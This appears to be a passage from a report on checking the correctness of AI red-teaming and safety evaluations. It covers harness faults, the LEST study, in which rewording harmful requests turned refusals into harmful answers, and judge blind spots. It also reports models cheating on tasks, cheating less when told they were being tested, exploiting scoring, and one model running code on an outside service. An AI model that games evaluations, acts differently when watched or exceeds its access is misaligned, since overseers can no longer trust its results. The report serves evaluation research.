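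Testing can also make a low score stronger evidence. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that attacks on the model never succeed and that they succeed 5% of the time. There is also a probability f that the harness has a fault that makes it report 0% for every model. If attacks succeed 5% of the time, a working harness has only a 0.004% chance of finding no success in 200 attempts. After a result of 0%, the probability that the model is vulnerable is therefore almost exactly

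$$\frac{0.5f}{0.5f + 0.5} = \frac{f}{1+f}$$

If the probability f that the harness is faulty is 10%, the probability that the model is vulnerable is 9%. Running another 2,000 attacks would not lower that 9%, because a faulty harness would report 0% for those too. But if the harness passes tests that detect 90% of such faults, both probabilities fall to 1.1%.

The 90% would have to come from something like a mutation score, which measures only the share of planted faults that the tests detect. The calculation also assumes that the judge and dataset are valid, so it does not answer Chouldechova and colleagues.

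### Starting from the developer's own claims

Tests can also start from the safety claims. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, an October 2026 study from Oregon State University, presents LEST, a method that derives tests from a model's system card, the document in which a developer describes the model's safety and evaluation results. LEST tests the target model rather than the harness, and its "mutations" are edits to the requests.

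The researchers searched the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for claims about self-harm, violence and bias. A program extracted 178 candidate statements, and three researchers accepted 56 of them as claims. Only 29 of the 56 could be tested by prompting the model. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat.

The researchers then took 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark, SORRY-Bench, and checked which claims each request tested. A request did not count as testing a claim just because they shared a topic. Together, the requests tested 17 of the 29 claims, so the benchmark provided no evidence about the other 12.

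A harmful answer does not contradict every claim, either. One claim was that models would "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", which is consistent with a harmful answer. The researchers found 11 claims that a harmful answer would contradict, and the requests covered nine of them.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. LEST reworded the requests in seven ways, such as paraphrasing them or replacing one social group with another, and sent 1,836 new versions to each model. Three classifiers, deciding by majority vote, found 312 cases in which a refusal had turned into a harmful answer, but human reviewers confirmed only 19. The failure rate among new versions of requests the models had originally refused was therefore 9.1% according to the classifiers and 0.6% according to the reviewers.

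Many of the false alarms came from edits that had removed the harmful intent. In a sample of 150 edited requests, 89% kept the original intent, but only 28% of the 312 apparent failures did. Models are more likely to answer a request once its harmful part is gone, so these edits are overrepresented among the failures. Checking a random sample of edits is therefore not enough to validate the failures. Rerunning the tests did not remove the false alarms either, since about 80% of the replies in four reruns still counted as harmful answers.

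The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims. They are strong evidence that the models do not always refuse such requests, but whether they refute the claims depends on how one reads the claims. One claim, from a bias test, was that Opus 4.8's habit of abstaining "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". When the model answered an edited request with a list of ethnic slurs, the researchers counted this as a counterexample. Anthropic could reply that the claim was only about the bias test. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately on which claims a harmful answer would contradict (kappa = 0.46).

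The true number of failures may also be higher than 19, because people reviewed only the cases that the classifiers flagged. For the other three claims, the researchers report observing no counterexample, but they do not call the claims verified.

### The same model in several roles

Language models now write and validate test cases, grade the replies and serve as the targets. Models from the same family may share blind spots. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the same Qwen model helped write attacks and then graded the replies.

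Suppose one model writes the test cases, another validates them, and a third is the judge under test, and each misses 10% of the ways to hide harmful content. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of these ways, but if they miss the same ones, all three miss 10%, and the test results don't show this. SANE uses GPT-5.2 to validate tests, so it carries this risk when the judge has similar weaknesses.

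Using different models helps, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. LEST's three classifiers were different models, yet the reviewers rejected most of their majority verdicts. In 135 of the 312 cases, the edit had kept the harmful intent or its effect was unclear. In 94 of these, the reviewers found that the target model had not really complied. Having people label a sample of replies is the most direct way to check for errors the models share, provided the sample includes replies that all the models classified as harmless.

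### Targets that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, which can affect a red-teaming score in the same way as losing some of the attacks. Suppose the target detects that 80 of the 200 attempts are tests and refuses those regardless of content. Only the other 120 provide evidence about real use, so with a judge that catches 76% of harmful replies, the upper limit is again 3.2%. If the target detects 190 attempts, the limit is 34%.

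The evidence on how recognising an evaluation affects a model's behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour as agents in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six behaved less safely in the evaluations, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions.

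*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the more worrying pattern, in a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. The model was given a task that it could complete by cheating. Adding one line that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. This is a metamorphic test of the target model, since an honest model should behave the same with and without the line. The experiment covers a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

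A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always change its behaviour. According to OpenAI, the research organisation Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still answered correctly, although it showed signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the control condition.

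Tests with stubs cannot reveal this problem, because a stub can't recognise a test. Evaluators can search the target model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so this check may become less reliable.

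### Tools and published reports

Ugale's *muteval* (2026), a free program whose version 0.12.0 came out in October, is one of the first tools to apply mutation testing to language model evaluations. It makes the system under test worse, for instance by deleting an instruction from its prompt or substituting a weaker model, and checks whether the existing evaluation detects the change. It mutates the target, not the harness code, so it would not plant a fault such as counting a judge crash as safe.

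In the tool's own example, the evaluation detected 7 of 21 mutants, a score of 33%. The tool also prints an "effective score" of 70%, which excludes 11 mutants whose output did not change. Some of these may be equivalent to the original system, but others may only look equivalent because no test case depends on the deleted instruction. Excluding those hides a gap in the evaluation, so the true score may lie between the two.

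The tool has several safeguards against the vacuous results that Hill and Bhadra found in their own measuring programs. It does not compute a score if the original system fails the evaluation, and it treats an empty or unreadable reply from the judge as an error.

Some evaluators publish checks of their own graders. UK AISI describes a monitor that searches transcripts for cheating. To estimate how much cheating it misses, the institute ran the monitor on cases people had found by hand, and it reports the monitor's counts as lower bounds. A configuration error made one of the evaluations impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. A scripted solver, like those in some agent benchmarks, could have exposed the error before the run.

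The evaluator METR has published a correction of this kind. It first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the transcripts and excluded successes that came from exploiting the scoring, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

A system card may report a problem without measuring its effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But according to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Readers therefore cannot adjust the safety results for it.

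Neither cheema nor the LEST researchers set out to check whether system cards report tests of the harness. To support a low ASR, a card would have to state how many attacks reached the model, how often the judge misses harmful replies, and the harness's results on targets with known behaviour. OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators report the claim they tested, the exact setup and budget, and their checks for problems such as refusals, faulty tasks and exploited scoring rules. These recommendations cover the validity of results more than the correctness of the harness code.

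### Official guidance

The US standards agency NIST is developing NIST AI 800-2, guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a first draft until 31 March 2026 and describes adoption as voluntary. NIST has also drafted a broader framework, AI 200-2, to help organisations design their own evaluations. Comments on that draft closed on 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

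The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more detailed advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), which builds on the first draft of NIST AI 800-2 and still links to that draft. The network ran the joint test of Llama-3.1 under an earlier name, and its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

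The Network asks evaluators to give each version of the code a number, divide it into interchangeable parts, and document what it measures and its known limitations. Planted faults and targets with known behaviour are not among these coding practices. But several of its other recommendations would help to find the errors described in this report:

- Begin with small runs to catch bugs before paying for a full one.
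- Keep complete logs of the target model's replies and the judge's verdicts, along with the exact version of the code.
- Compare the judge's labels with human labels on a representative sample.
- Read transcripts, especially of failed runs and unusual outputs.
- Investigate large differences from published scores.

The Network advises reporting any remarks the model makes about being tested, while bearing in mind that the model may recognize a test without saying so.

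The guidance explicitly excludes red teaming and focuses on tests of ability. This matters most for its advice to compare scores with published ones, because a new attack on a new model has no published score.

According to the Network, an appendix to the safety chapter of Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that an error in the method does not explain the result, so tests of the harness are direct evidence for it. They also support reproducibility, because a harness that gives different results for the same stored replies is not reproducible. External validity means that the results carry over to real conditions, and it needs the other kinds of evidence discussed above.

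### What the checks cost

Testing the code takes the fewest resources, because with stubs it mainly requires the developer's time. Connecting *muteval* to a real system takes about an hour, according to its documentation. The tool calls live models, so it lets users cap the number of calls and reuse stored results.

Such tests can save more model calls than they use. If a bug loses 40% of the attacks, the evaluator needs 333 attempts to deliver 200. Fixing the bug gives the same upper limit with 133 fewer calls to the target model and the judge.

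Checking the judge takes more work. To estimate a detection rate of about 76% to within 5 percentage points, people have to label about 280 harmful replies. If only 2% of the target's replies are harmful, finding that many means reading about 14,000. Writing or editing harmful replies takes much less work, but the judge may be better or worse at detecting those than the target's own.

The strength of the attack can take the most resources to check, because more effort may always help. In a UK AISI test of how well models attack computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The Network acknowledges that evaluators with few resources will have to choose between checks, but it does not say which should come first.
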